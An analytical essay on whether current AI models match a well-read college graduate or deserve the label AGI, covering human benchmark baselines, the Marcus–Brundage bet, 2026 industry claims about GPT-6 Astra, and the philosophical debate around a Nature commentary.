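Akpan's figures suggest that "well-read college graduate" describes a minority of graduates. If 12 per cent of adults read at the highest level and 37 per cent have degrees, then at most about a third of graduates can read at that level, even if nobody without a degree does. This is a rough estimate, since his literacy groups add up to 104 per cent and the two surveys may cover different adults. It would be better to give models the questions from a survey such as the OECD's Programme for the International Assessment of Adult Competencies, which tests reading and number skills, and compare their scores with those of adults with degrees.

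Romero and colleagues propose comparing models with everyone in the world. They object that researchers usually compare models with whoever is easy to recruit, such as their own graduate students. On their scale, the level of a question is

L = −log_B(p)

where p is the share of the world's population that could answer it and B sets how quickly the levels become harder. If B is 10, one person in ten could answer a level 1 question and one in a thousand could answer a level 3 question. Each ability has its own scale, so a model might be at level 4 for knowledge and level 2 for reasoning.

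Nobody has tested the whole world, so Romero and colleagues use a language model to estimate p. They give it a known group's results on a question, such as those of pupils in an international school survey, and describe how the world's population differs in age, schooling and health. They checked the method by having the model predict a whole sample's results from a subgroup's, and they report low errors for the best version. That is encouraging, but extrapolating from school pupils and volunteers to all of humanity still depends on a language model's guess. In their early results, current AI ranks higher relative to people on knowledge than on other abilities. A graduate placed on the same scales would probably show a different pattern.

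### How test conditions move the human score

Most benchmarks have no human score. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of papers that introduce benchmarks, found a human score in 146 of them and none in 305. When a benchmark does have a human score, that score depends heavily on how the researchers ran the test.

The comparison depends heavily on whether the human is a specialist and whether the model is compared with one person or a group. For *ChemExplain* (2026), eight chemists each answered the same 600 questions about explanations in chemistry. They averaged 73.3 per cent, but at least five of the eight chose the right answer on 94.0 per cent of the questions, so a majority vote would have scored at least that. One chemist scored 94.1 per cent on questions from his own field. GPT-5.4 made 140 errors, which would be a score of about 77 per cent. It therefore did slightly better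 than the average chemist across the whole subject, but much worse than a majority vote of the eight or the one chemist in his own field.

Access to tools can matter as much as knowledge. Margondai and colleagues describe a study in which an AI system correctly diagnosed at least 80 per cent of 304 difficult cases from a medical journal, while 21 physicians averaged 20 per cent. The physicians were generalists, and the researchers barred them from using a search engine or consulting colleagues, which a doctor with a baffling patient would do. The researchers also had ties to Microsoft, whose system they were testing. The result shows that the system had a great deal of medical knowledge, but it is weak evidence of how the system compares with a doctor at work.

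*AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether a model can build AI agents for business tasks, went to the other extreme by letting its human participants use Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8. This is realistic, because programmers now work that way, but the baseline measures a person and a model together. Two people attempted each task, with a flexible limit of four hours. The AI agent did worse than the better of the two on most tasks, but this would happen about two times in three even if the agent and both people were equally good. On three of the tasks the agent did no better than either person, which is stronger evidence against it. Overall, the researchers found neither side consistently ahead.

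Time limits can reverse a result. In a comparison on machine-learning research tasks that Margondai and colleagues cite, the best agents scored about four times as high as human experts when each had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high as the agents when each had 32 hours. The agents were 2024 models, and experts would need longer to overtake current ones, but the reason probably still applies. A person spends much of the first two hours reading and setting up, which a model does in minutes, and then keeps making progress after the model stops producing useful ideas. The 2026 study of research agents that left most of their budgets unused found something similar.

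A short time limit and a small sample can make people look very weak at a task. For *K-BrowseComp* (2026), four native Korean speakers searched the web for the answers to 60 questions. Each question went to one person, who had one attempt and limited time, and together they got 15 per cent right. GAIA's annotators, who also searched the web for short factual answers, got 92 per cent. With only 60 questions, the Korean group's long-run score could easily be anywhere from about 8 to 26 per cent, and results from four people are weak evidence about anyone else. *K-BrowseComp* presents the result as a measure of how hard the answers are to find in a limited time, and cautions that people with more time or specialised tools might do better.

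Pay probably affects scores too, because it affects effort. A Mechanical Turk worker who earns the same for a right answer as for a wrong one has little reason to spend five minutes on a question about thyroid surgery. The workers who took MMLU scored 34.5 per cent, which means they knew only about one answer in eight if they guessed at random on the rest. They might have worked out some of those for a bonus.

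*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a proposed standard for reporting tests of AI in chemistry and biology. Under it, developers should publish the number of human participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited and their working conditions, and developers without a human baseline should explain why. With those details, a reader could at least tell whether the "experts" were professors or students and how long they had to work.

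### Two opposite charges of bias

Critics disagree about whether the usual tests favour models or people. Some, including Melanie Mitchell, think the tests favour models because they leave out physical, social and long-running tasks that models would fail.

For good practical reasons, benchmark designers often choose tasks that are easy to grade. These tasks tend to be clear and self-contained, and models are better at them than at the rest of a graduate's work. Hendrycks and colleagues chose multiple-choice questions for MMLU because free writing is so hard to grade. Mialon and colleagues added details to GAIA's questions until each had only one right answer, and acknowledged that real users ask vaguer questions. They also left out any task that required posting a comment or booking a meeting, to avoid spamming real websites.

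Models score lower on tests that include the missing tasks. Margondai and colleagues report that the best agents completed about 30 per cent of 175 tasks in a simulated software company, where they had to deal with simulated colleagues as well as write code. In a long simulation of running a vending-machine business, every model had some runs in which it fell into a loop of errors and never recovered. Those results come from older models. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2026 report that robots succeed at only 12 per cent of real household tasks.

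The figure for household tasks has little bearing on the claim about graduates, because few graduates are hired to do housework. Working with colleagues and carrying out long projects matter more, because they take up much of a graduate's working week. The critics' charge is therefore right about the tasks that matter most to an employer, but weaker when they extend it to every human ability.

The opposite argument, made in 2023, is that tests built around human skills understate what models can do. Someone who reads "The Danube flows into the Black" will notice that the next word is "Sea", because people care about that fact. A language model is trained to predict every word in its data, including unremarkable ones such as "flows" after "The Danube", and gets equal credit for each. According to this argument, even GPT-2 was better than people at predicting text in general. GPT-4 then came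 to rival people at examinations, which are among the few things people practise hardest, although nearly all of its training had aimed at something else. In the same way, a novelist who came to rival leading scientists merely by trying to write better stories would seem astonishingly clever.

There is some truth in this. A test in English gives a model no credit for knowing fifty other languages, and no benchmark with a human baseline can give much credit for things that no human can do. IEEE Spectrum also warns of false negatives, in which a test-taker looks stupid only because it is unfamiliar with the procedure or has trouble perceiving the questions. GPT-4's struggle with plug-ins on GAIA may be partly an example. The same article's example of a false positive is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's unspoken cues.

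But the argument doesn't support the claim that models are as intelligent as a graduate. Almost nobody needs a machine to guess the next word of an ordinary sentence, however hard that is, and anyone who compares a model's intelligence to a graduate's has already chosen human skills as the standard. The argument is more useful as a warning that a model that falls short of a graduate on a graduate's tasks may still be far better than her at something else. Treating it as a slightly less intelligent graduate would lead people to misjudge what it can do.

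### Fixing the tasks in advance

Someone who has seen the results and wants a particular verdict can usually find a set of weights that produces it. One remedy is to agree on the tasks first. In December 2024 Gary Marcus made a public bet about ten tasks with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and was optimistic about AI's progress. Under the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027. They agreed that such a result would be strong evidence for the "general" in artificial general intelligence.

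| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film, including when to laugh; answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text; write short biographies and obituaries without inventing anything; learn almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without made-up cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
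| The most accomplished people | Write Pulitzer-level books; write Oscar-level screenplays; make Nobel-level discoveries; turn published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

Counting each of the ten tasks once is still a choice of weights, and the pass mark makes this bet very demanding. A system that could do every task on the list that ordinary adults and experts can do would complete six and lose. To win, it would also need at least two of the four that are beyond nearly everyone. No ordinary graduate would pass, so a failure in 2027 would be little evidence about whether models have reached a graduate's intelligence. The four tasks for ordinary adults would test that better, especially if real graduates did them too.

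The rules are generous in other ways. Judges acceptable to both sides can count a task as done if it is technically feasible with roughly a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of a person's work, which is far more than an employer would pay for an obituary. Several systems may share the tasks, each with some tailoring, as long as there aren't ten separate systems. Marcus and Brundage also left out physical tasks, such as cooking in a strange kitchen, so that the bet would not depend on progress in robotics.

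Brundage accepted odds of ten to one, promising $20,000 to charity against Marcus's $2,000. In an ordinary bet, he would need a chance of winning above about 91 per cent to make those odds worth taking, but both men have pledged to donate their amounts whoever wins. A January 2025 copy of Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* shows 54 forecasters giving Marcus an 83 per cent chance of winning. Marcus also predicted that no single system would manage more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025, according to *2025 in AI predictions*.

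GPT-6 Astra's results are relevant to some of the tasks but don't settle them. Its play on ARC-AGI-3 is evidence that it can learn new games quickly, but those games are simple puzzles, and the bet requires it to do the same with almost any video game. It also translated one long proof, chosen by its developer, into a form that a computer can check. The agreed test for that task is to do this for 20 papers from different areas of mathematics and get all 20 right.

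The bet can settle which of two people made the better forecast, on terms that neither can change later. This is useful because people arguing about AI often adopt new definitions after each result. Much still depends on the judges, because reasonable people can disagree about whether a novel deserves a Pulitzer.

In September 2026, AGI Society, which publishes research on general AI, took a broader approach and compared Astra's results with a long list of tests that researchers had proposed over the years, many of them well before the current models existed. It did this because Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had said that he personally thought "we're there", but neither had given a definition or a test.

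The list includes several tests that would measure the graduate claim more directly than any multiple-choice benchmark. In the Robot Student Test, a machine has to enrol at a university, take the same classes as everyone else and earn a degree. GPT-4 attempted a partial version of this with the physics degree in Hull and failed the compulsory laboratory work. In the Nilsson Employment Test, a machine has to do the jobs that people are paid to do. For Turing's imitation game, the comparison refers to earlier GPT models, which may be reasonable evidence about the company's technology, but Astra itself has not taken the test.

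The scores that AGI Society lists for Astra range widely. Astra got a near-perfect score on FrontierMath's hardest problems, 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench. Someone could make Astra look brilliant or mediocre by choosing which of these scores to cite. Without a human score for comparison, 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench could be far below or far above what a graduate would get.

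Toby Walsh, an AI researcher quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, suspects that the word "general" means "there will never be a single test" for AGI. AGI Society's comparison can show which proposed tests Astra has passed and which it has never taken. That is enough to challenge an unsupported announcement that AGI has arrived, but not to establish whether Astra has reached a graduate's level, which would require weighting the tests and having graduates take them.

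## Whether the word "human-level" fits

Jensen Huang and Greg Brockman said in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, without defining the term. People often explain it as AI with "human-level" intelligence, but they use that phrase in at least four senses.

In its weakest sense, "human-level" only requires a system to have some general intelligence, meaning that it can tackle many kinds of problems, even if badly. A calculator doesn't qualify because it only does arithmetic. A stronger sense requires the system to match a typical person on most mental tasks. Some people mean that it could replace workers in most jobs, and others that it does every mental task at least as well as a person.

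A system could meet either of the two most demanding senses of "human-level" without meeting the other. It might match people at everything but cost too much to replace them, or it might replace most office workers but be very bad at something no employer pays for, such as guessing what a friend would like for her birthday.

The table applies all four senses to GPT-6 Astra.

| Sense of "human-level" | Evidence | Does Astra qualify? |
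|---|---|---|
| Generally intelligent to some degree | Strong results in mathematics, programming and unfamiliar games | Yes |
| Equal to a typical person on most mental tasks | Far better than most people at mathematics, and more efficient than the median player on most levels of ARC-AGI-3, but few tests of everyday tasks include typical people | Probably, for tasks done on a computer |
| Able to replace people in most jobs | OpenAI reports a score of 59.3 per cent on the professional tasks in Agents' Last Exam, according to AGI Society; on Snorkel AI's version 1.1 of the test, Astra fully passes 42.6 per cent of tasks | Probably not |
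| No worse than a person at any mental task | Fails many tasks that people do for a living | Almost certainly not |

GPT-4 also qualified in the weakest sense, so anyone who calls Astra human-level and means only that is saying nothing new about it.

### Claims about the models of 2023

*Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), by a team at Microsoft, OpenAI's commercial partner, made a cautious claim of this kind about an early version of GPT-4. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, recalls that people largely agreed about what the model had done but disputed whether it counted as general intelligence.

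People disagreed even more about where GPT-4 was leading. IEEE Spectrum's *The AI Apocalypse* summarised the views of 22 prominent people in AI in the summer of 2023. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, took GPT-4 as a clear sign that AGI was imminent. The roboticist Rodney Brooks said the field was no closer to AGI than 30 years earlier. Brooks's view is much harder to defend now that GPT-4's successors can learn unfamiliar games.

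Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig of Stanford University went further than the Microsoft team in a 2023 essay and said that AGI was already here. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that Agüera y Arcas still thinks so. He treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions, so a pocket calculator can be superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate. He argues that once a model has learned to predict the next word well, it can also attempt an open-ended range of tasks nobody trained it for.

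In people, language is a separate faculty. Musser points out that someone with brain damage can lose the use of words and still do mathematics or play chess. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no clean division between language and reasoning. He may be right, but his definition of AGI is very loose. If a barely articulate program can qualify, an employer can't tell from the label whether the program is useful.

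*Levels of AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, uses the same two dimensions but grades performance as well as breadth. It defines five levels (emerging, competent, expert, virtuoso and superhuman) by comparison with percentiles of human performance. Each level can apply to narrow or general systems, and autonomy is graded separately. The framework placed the frontier language models of its time at "Emerging AGI", the lowest general level. Most earlier ideas of AGI correspond to "Competent AGI", which no public system had then reached.

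Agüera y Arcas and the DeepMind team both thought that the language models of 2023 were general but not yet very good. They seem to disagree about whether AGI existed that year, mainly because they disagreed about which level deserved the name.

A single level, such as "human-level", describes a system poorly when its abilities are uneven, even if the system is general. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* discusses the philosopher Susan Schneider's idea of "savant" AI, which far surpasses people in some areas and falls far below them in others. Schneider uses the idea to criticise the common assumption that AI will progress from narrow ability to human-level general intelligence and then to superintelligence. If she is right, AI may never be at human level in every area at once, because its strengths will be superhuman long before its weaknesses disappear.

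### The argument in *Nature*

Four academics made the most discussed case that current models are generally intelligent. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary that *Nature* published in February, combine philosophy, computer science and linguistics. (Their co-author Leon Bergen is not the Bergen who ran the Turing tests with Jones.) From the accounts by Daily Nous and by Erika Johnson of UC San Diego, one can reconstruct the argument as follows:

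1. Individual people have general intelligence.
2. No person is free of error or has mastered every field, so general intelligence requires neither perfection nor universality.
3. We attribute general intelligence to other people because of their behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside their heads.
4. The same evidence should count for a machine as for a person.
5. Current language models supply at least as much of this evidence as we demand of people.
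6. Therefore current language models have general intelligence.

Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation, as tested by the Turing test. The middle tier includes gold medals at olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning. They say that frontier models have reached these two tiers. The top tier is revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which they don't require for general intelligence because hardly any people achieve them. Chen told Johnson that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too."

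They also argue that a model doesn't need a body to be intelligent, since we would call an alien intelligent even if we knew it only by radio, and Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not diminish his intelligence. They answer the objection that models don't set their own goals by comparing a model to an oracle that answers accurately but only when asked. They concede that models invent facts, but reply that people have false memories and often assert them with confidence. They also accept that models need far more data than children, but argue that a chess master who took ten years to learn the game plays as well as one who took a year.

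The reply about bodies is the most convincing, at least for the graduate claim. We don't think a graduate is less intelligent because she can't walk. Will Conner, commenting on Daily Nous, answers that Hawking had a body, and that people who think bodies matter usually care whether a system can adapt to feedback from its surroundings. That objection is better, but Astra's efficient play in unfamiliar games shows that a program without a body can adapt to feedback, though only in simple surroundings.

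### Testing the premises

Chen and colleagues assume the first premise and say that Turing would have done so too. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran doubts this in the same Daily Nous discussion. Turing showed that one computing machine could imitate any other, but Easwaran sees no clear sign that he thought intelligence was universal in the same way. People may just be good at the range of tasks they evolved to handle. If so, "general" means having a range about as broad as a person's, and a machine could have an equally broad but different range. The argument could still hold, but its conclusion would have less bearing on whether a model can do what a graduate does.

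A person can know nothing about whole fields and still be intelligent, as a chemist who knows no law is. It doesn't follow that a system can lack any given ability and still be intelligent. Nearly every healthy adult can learn a colleague's name on Monday and use it on Friday, so a system that needed written notes to do this would have a different kind of gap from the chemist's ignorance of law.

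Daniel Story finds a related inconsistency in Chen and colleagues' argument. They start from the common definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. When critics mention tasks that involve movement, Chen and colleagues reply that this shows a bias towards humans, but their definition already uses humans as the standard. The word "almost" allows a few exceptions, though they need a reason for choosing those exceptions other than that models fail at them.

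Tim Maudlin, another philosopher, attacks the third and fourth premises. He imagines a look-up table that contains a suitable reply to every possible typed conversation. The table would behave intelligently without being intelligent, so intelligence can't consist only of behaviour. That seems right, but Chen and colleagues need behaviour only as evidence of intelligence. Such a table would be larger than the visible universe, so it isn't a serious rival explanation for what models do. Maudlin replies that language models now prove that an unintelligent system can be much smaller, but this assumes that they are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

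Maudlin's stronger argument is that Turing's comparison with other people leaves out background knowledge. A shopper can recognise real fruit at a glance, but not if she knows that someone has filled the shop with convincing fakes. Engineers built language models to produce text like a person's, so he thinks we should be just as careful with them.

A simple calculation shows how much such knowledge can matter. By Bayes' rule,

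odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the behaviour is from an intelligent system than from an unintelligent one. Suppose that a good conversation has a ratio of 20. If we began with odds of 99 to 1 that a stranger was intelligent, they rise to 1,980 to 1. If we began with odds of 1 to 99 for a machine, they rise only to 20 to 99, a probability of about 17 per cent. Demanding more evidence from the machine is therefore reasonable and need not be a bias. But a second, independent piece of evidence with the same ratio would raise the machine's probability to about 80 per cent, so a sceptical starting point can't support a permanent refusal.

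The numbers are invented, and much of the real disagreement is about the ratio. Fluent small talk is weak evidence of intelligence if any program trained on enough conversation would produce it. Winning an unfamiliar game is better evidence, because it is harder to explain how an unintelligent program could win.

*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, disputes the fifth premise. It is the longer version of a reply they published in *Nature*. They argue that success on tests is weak evidence of flexibility and reliability in new situations, which were central to the original idea of AGI. They mention pigeons that learned to distinguish photographs with people in them from photographs without people. The birds could sort pictures they had never seen, but nobody concluded that they could reason flexibly about people.

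They also describe an experiment in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources, often reaching the same verdict by different criteria. When evidence was sparse or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident answers even when the material included warnings about the uncertainty. This weakens Chen and colleagues' reply about invented facts. Experts make mistakes too, but they usually have some idea of where they might be wrong, and their colleagues rely on that when deciding what to check. The models in Akimitsu's economics study had a similar fault, since they rated problems as easier when an irrelevant passage had made the problems harder.

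Quattrociocchi and colleagues go too far when they say that similar behaviour provides no insight into the processes behind it. In their own experiment, they inferred different processes from behaviour by examining confidence and criteria as well as final answers. Both the experiment and the pigeons show that researchers need more varied tests.

Their economic evidence is weaker. They cite an estimate that AI automation would raise productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years, but this forecast for the whole economy depends on how firms adopt AI as well as on what AI can do.

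No test could settle the disagreement behind the reply about the chess masters, because both views are reasonable but concern different things. Chen and colleagues are comparing skill, so they think two players who play equally well are equally good, however long each took to learn. Chollet defines intelligence by the ability to gain skill, so by his definition the faster learner is more intelligent.

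Elisa Freschi objects on Daily Nous that the gap between an infant and a language model is too vast for the comparison with chess to hold. Amodei called the gap a real puzzle in his February interview with Patel. He suggested that a model's initial training falls somewhere between human learning and human evolution, because an infant's brain starts with much of its structure in place, while a model starts from random numbers. On that view, comparing a model's reading with one childhood leaves out millions of years of human evolution. This may explain part of the gap, but nobody knows how much.

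The argument succeeds for general intelligence to some degree, if solving new problems counts as evidence and small talk counts for little. It doesn't show that a model matches a graduate in every ability she needs. *Turing cycles* (2026), a reply to the commentary, makes a similar point about its title. It describes human-level intelligence as a "complicated grab bag of abilities", so models may have it only in some senses.

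### The claims of 2026

Several people who announced or denied the arrival of AGI in 2026 used very different standards, and most stood to gain from being believed.

| Speaker | Position in 2026 | Standard, where given | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen Huang | AGI achieved, then "AGI has arrived" in September | Earlier in the year, an agent that creates a billion-dollar app | His company, Nvidia, sells the chips that AI developers use |
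| Greg Brockman | "70 to 80% there", then "we're there" in September | Earlier in the year, nearly any intellectual task done on a computer | President of OpenAI, which makes Astra |
| Dario Amodei | Not "basically at AGI", in February | A "country of geniuses in a data center" | Chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude |
| Demis Hassabis | AGI in 2028 or 2029 | Continuous learning, better memory and consistent reasoning | Head of Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini |
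| Gary Marcus | Not close | Flexible and reliable performance in new situations | Author and long-standing public critic of language models |
| Ethan Mollick | "Almost" AGI, in the autumn | As good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer | Writes books on AI and had early access to the model |

According to R&D World, Huang told Lex Fridman that AGI already existed, but the app he had in mind could go viral briefly and then fade. He said there was zero chance that 100,000 such agents could build Nvidia. AGI that meets his earlier standard therefore can't do what his own staff did, which would surprise most people who read only the headline.

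Brockman moved from "70 to 80% there" to "we're there" within months. Astra's results came out between the two statements and may have persuaded him. *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) notes that OpenAI made no official declaration. Brockman had suggested at the launch that people might look back on Astra as the beginning of the AGI era. Bauschard, who writes about education, takes this as a claim about history and calls Astra "proto-AGI".

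Under an October 2025 agreement, Microsoft would have special access to OpenAI's technology until OpenAI declared AGI, and a panel of independent experts would have to verify the declaration, as Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* explains. According to Aguilera Briones, the companies changed the terms in April 2026, making Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and no longer tying the remaining payments to technological milestones. By September, much less money depended directly on the AGI label, though it could still attract customers and investors.

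Amodei said that models had passed the level of a smart college student, but in the same interview he denied that AGI had arrived. When Patel described people who say that AGI is basically here and that only slow adoption hides it, Amodei replied, "I don't believe we're basically at AGI." He added that if a country of geniuses existed in a data centre, everyone in Washington would know. That standard is far above a graduate's intelligence, so his two positions are consistent, and his denial doesn't support sceptics of the graduate claim.

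Hassabis's forecast changed quickly. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that he predicted human-level AI within five to ten years in December 2025, around 2030 in May 2026, and then in 2028 or 2029. He admitted that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take AI more seriously.

Two researchers who used the term AGI long before the companies did are unconvinced by current models. Ben Goertzel, of the SingularityNET Foundation, told Musser that Astra did nothing for him that he couldn't do himself, though it worked faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. Joscha Bach, of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, thinks a truly intelligent system would have read far less than a person and learned better from it. Both want to build a different kind of AI, so they have a professional interest in the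 shortcomings of current models. Their complaints also set a high bar, because few graduates could do things that Goertzel can't, and Bach is describing a system that learns more efficiently than people do.

Marcus doubts that AGI should be the goal. In a talk quoted by R&D World, he said his favourite AI system is AlphaFold 3, which only predicts the structures of molecules. Melanie Mitchell, who has a professional interest in these questions but no product to sell, is more interested in what kind of intelligence models have. Her essay in The Yale Review, with "jagged" in its title, begins with the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski's 2023 question about what the nature of this intelligence is if it isn't human.

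Mollick was one of the few to state a definition before giving a verdict. His definition, in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, excludes physical work, dealing with people, and most whole jobs. He then gave Claude Fable 5.2 tasks from several fields. When he asked it to start a business that would take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month, it considered 22 ideas, chose a newsletter for equipment salespeople, and read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to write the first issues. He still found areas where it was far worse than people, but he no longer thought that simple errors or invented facts were the main problem. His definition makes clear what evidence would show how a model compares with "most experts", but one user's trials aren't enough to establish it.

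In November Elon Musk, whose company makes the competing Grok models, announced that AI had gone beyond AGI and reached superintelligence. He was impressed by an Anthropic researcher's announcement two days earlier that the researcher and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) reports that Musk presented no evidence of his own. LeCun answered that there was still no car that could drive itself everywhere, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. His example is a good argument against the claim that AI exceeds people at everything, but it has no bearing on whether the proof is correct.

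### One claim under six definitions

Aguilera Briones examined a claim very close to the graduate claim, that current models are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. He grouped definitions of AGI by what they count as an achievement, then asked whether the claim holds under each. He used evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the last column of the table adds what is known about Astra.

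| What counts | Example | Verdict on models of 2024–2025 | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beating people at tasks | "Better than people at most cognitive tasks" | Pass, if the chosen tasks are broad enough | Passes more easily |
| Replacing human labour | OpenAI's charter | Undecided without evidence that models replace workers | Still undecided |
| Position on a graded scale | *Levels of AGI* | "Emerging", below the level most people would call AGI | Probably higher than earlier models |
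| A full profile of mental abilities | The battery by Hendrycks and colleagues | Fail, largely because of long-term memory | No published score |
| Efficiency in learning new tasks | Chollet's ARC tests | Fail; the best competition entry scored 24 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 | Close to people on ARC-AGI-3, leaving aside the cost of training |
| Nothing, because no single definition is possible | The view that intelligence always involves value judgements | No verdict | No verdict |

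A model can count as human-level under the first row but not the fourth, even if both compare it with a well-educated adult. The first requires it to beat her on many selected tasks, while the fourth requires it to match her in every broad ability, including memory. The "human-level" claim, like many versions of the graduate claim, sounds impressive because people assume the more demanding meaning, but the evidence supports only the easier one.

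Aguilera Briones also scored each definition on whether it provides a usable test, requires breadth, states what role autonomy plays, specifies the comparison group and stays stable over time. The definition that models meet most easily scored worst, with partial testability and low scores on the other four criteria, mainly because its supporters can choose the tasks and the people models are compared with after seeing the results. The psychometric and learning-efficiency definitions scored high on testability, breadth and the comparison group.

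He chose the definitions, wrote the criteria and did the scoring himself, and he acknowledges that nobody has checked whether other people would reach the same scores. His criteria also favour definitions that can settle a public dispute. A precise definition, such as one based on a very exact test of abstract puzzles, may still measure something few people care about.

### Whether the dispute is only about a word

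One way to tell whether experts disagree only about terminology is to ban the words "human-level" and "AGI", ask both sides what they expect a model to do, and see whether their answers match.

Some of these disputes would end there. Huang could accept that no current model is a "country of geniuses", and Amodei could accept that an agent might make a popular app. Chen and colleagues don't claim that models set their own goals, and Marcus doesn't deny that models score well on tests. Quattrociocchi and colleagues spend some time on what AGI originally meant, which is a question about the term's history.

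People would still have reasons to dispute the label. Aguilera Briones compares "intelligence" with terms from politics and art that both describe and praise, so more facts never quite settle how to use them. The label can also affect contracts and regulation. A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) suggests that we care partly because we need to decide whether models deserve moral consideration. Agreeing on a definition of intelligence wouldn't decide this, since someone could think a system is intelligent and still doubt that it can suffer.

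Experts would still disagree about facts if they stopped using the word "human-level". Patel and Amodei both understand what it means for an editor to improve over six months, but they disagree about how much that matters and how soon a model will improve that way. A commenter on Leiter Reports says that models decide cases more like law students than like judges, because they learn from written opinions, which leave out some of the real reasons for a decision. If that is true, it would be a real weakness in a legal adviser, whether or not the model is called human-level.

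Experts also disagree about mechanisms. The statistician Gary Smith asked models to draw a possum with its body parts labelled. They drew the animal well but put the labels in nearly random places. The economist Allin Cottrell, who cites Smith's work, attributes the errors to the models' lack of experience of the physical world. Another participant in the same discussion thinks developers have merely attached the parts that handle images to the language model after training, and expects better engineering to solve the problem within one to three years. If models learn to label animals correctly but fail again on each new kind of drawing, Cottrell's explanation will look better.

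A similar argument concerns whether models only interpolate (fill gaps between examples they have seen) or can also extrapolate beyond them. One contributor to Leiter Reports objects that the distinction is hard to apply to language models, because their inputs vary in so many ways that almost any new one lies outside the examples, and because nobody can describe the training data exactly. He suggests looking inside models to see whether they carry out recognisable procedures. Finding such procedures would also help answer Maudlin's objection, since it would be evidence that a model isn't a large table of stored replies.

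Experts would make different forecasts even if they agreed on what "human-level" means. Marcus and Brundage agreed on ten tasks, a deadline and a pass mark, and still bet against each other. Amodei told Patel he was about 90 per cent confident that AI would amount to a "country of geniuses" within ten years, and had a hunch that it would take only one or two. Marcus thinks the gains from larger models and more data have already begun to shrink.

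Wording also affects forecasts. Aguilera Briones cites surveys in which experts gave a median date of 2047 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Firms and governments take time to adopt a technology, which may explain some of the 69-year gap, but the gap is far too long for that to be the only reason. Experts apparently give very different dates for similar achievements depending on how the question describes them, so a forecast of "human-level AI" is hard to interpret without the exact question.
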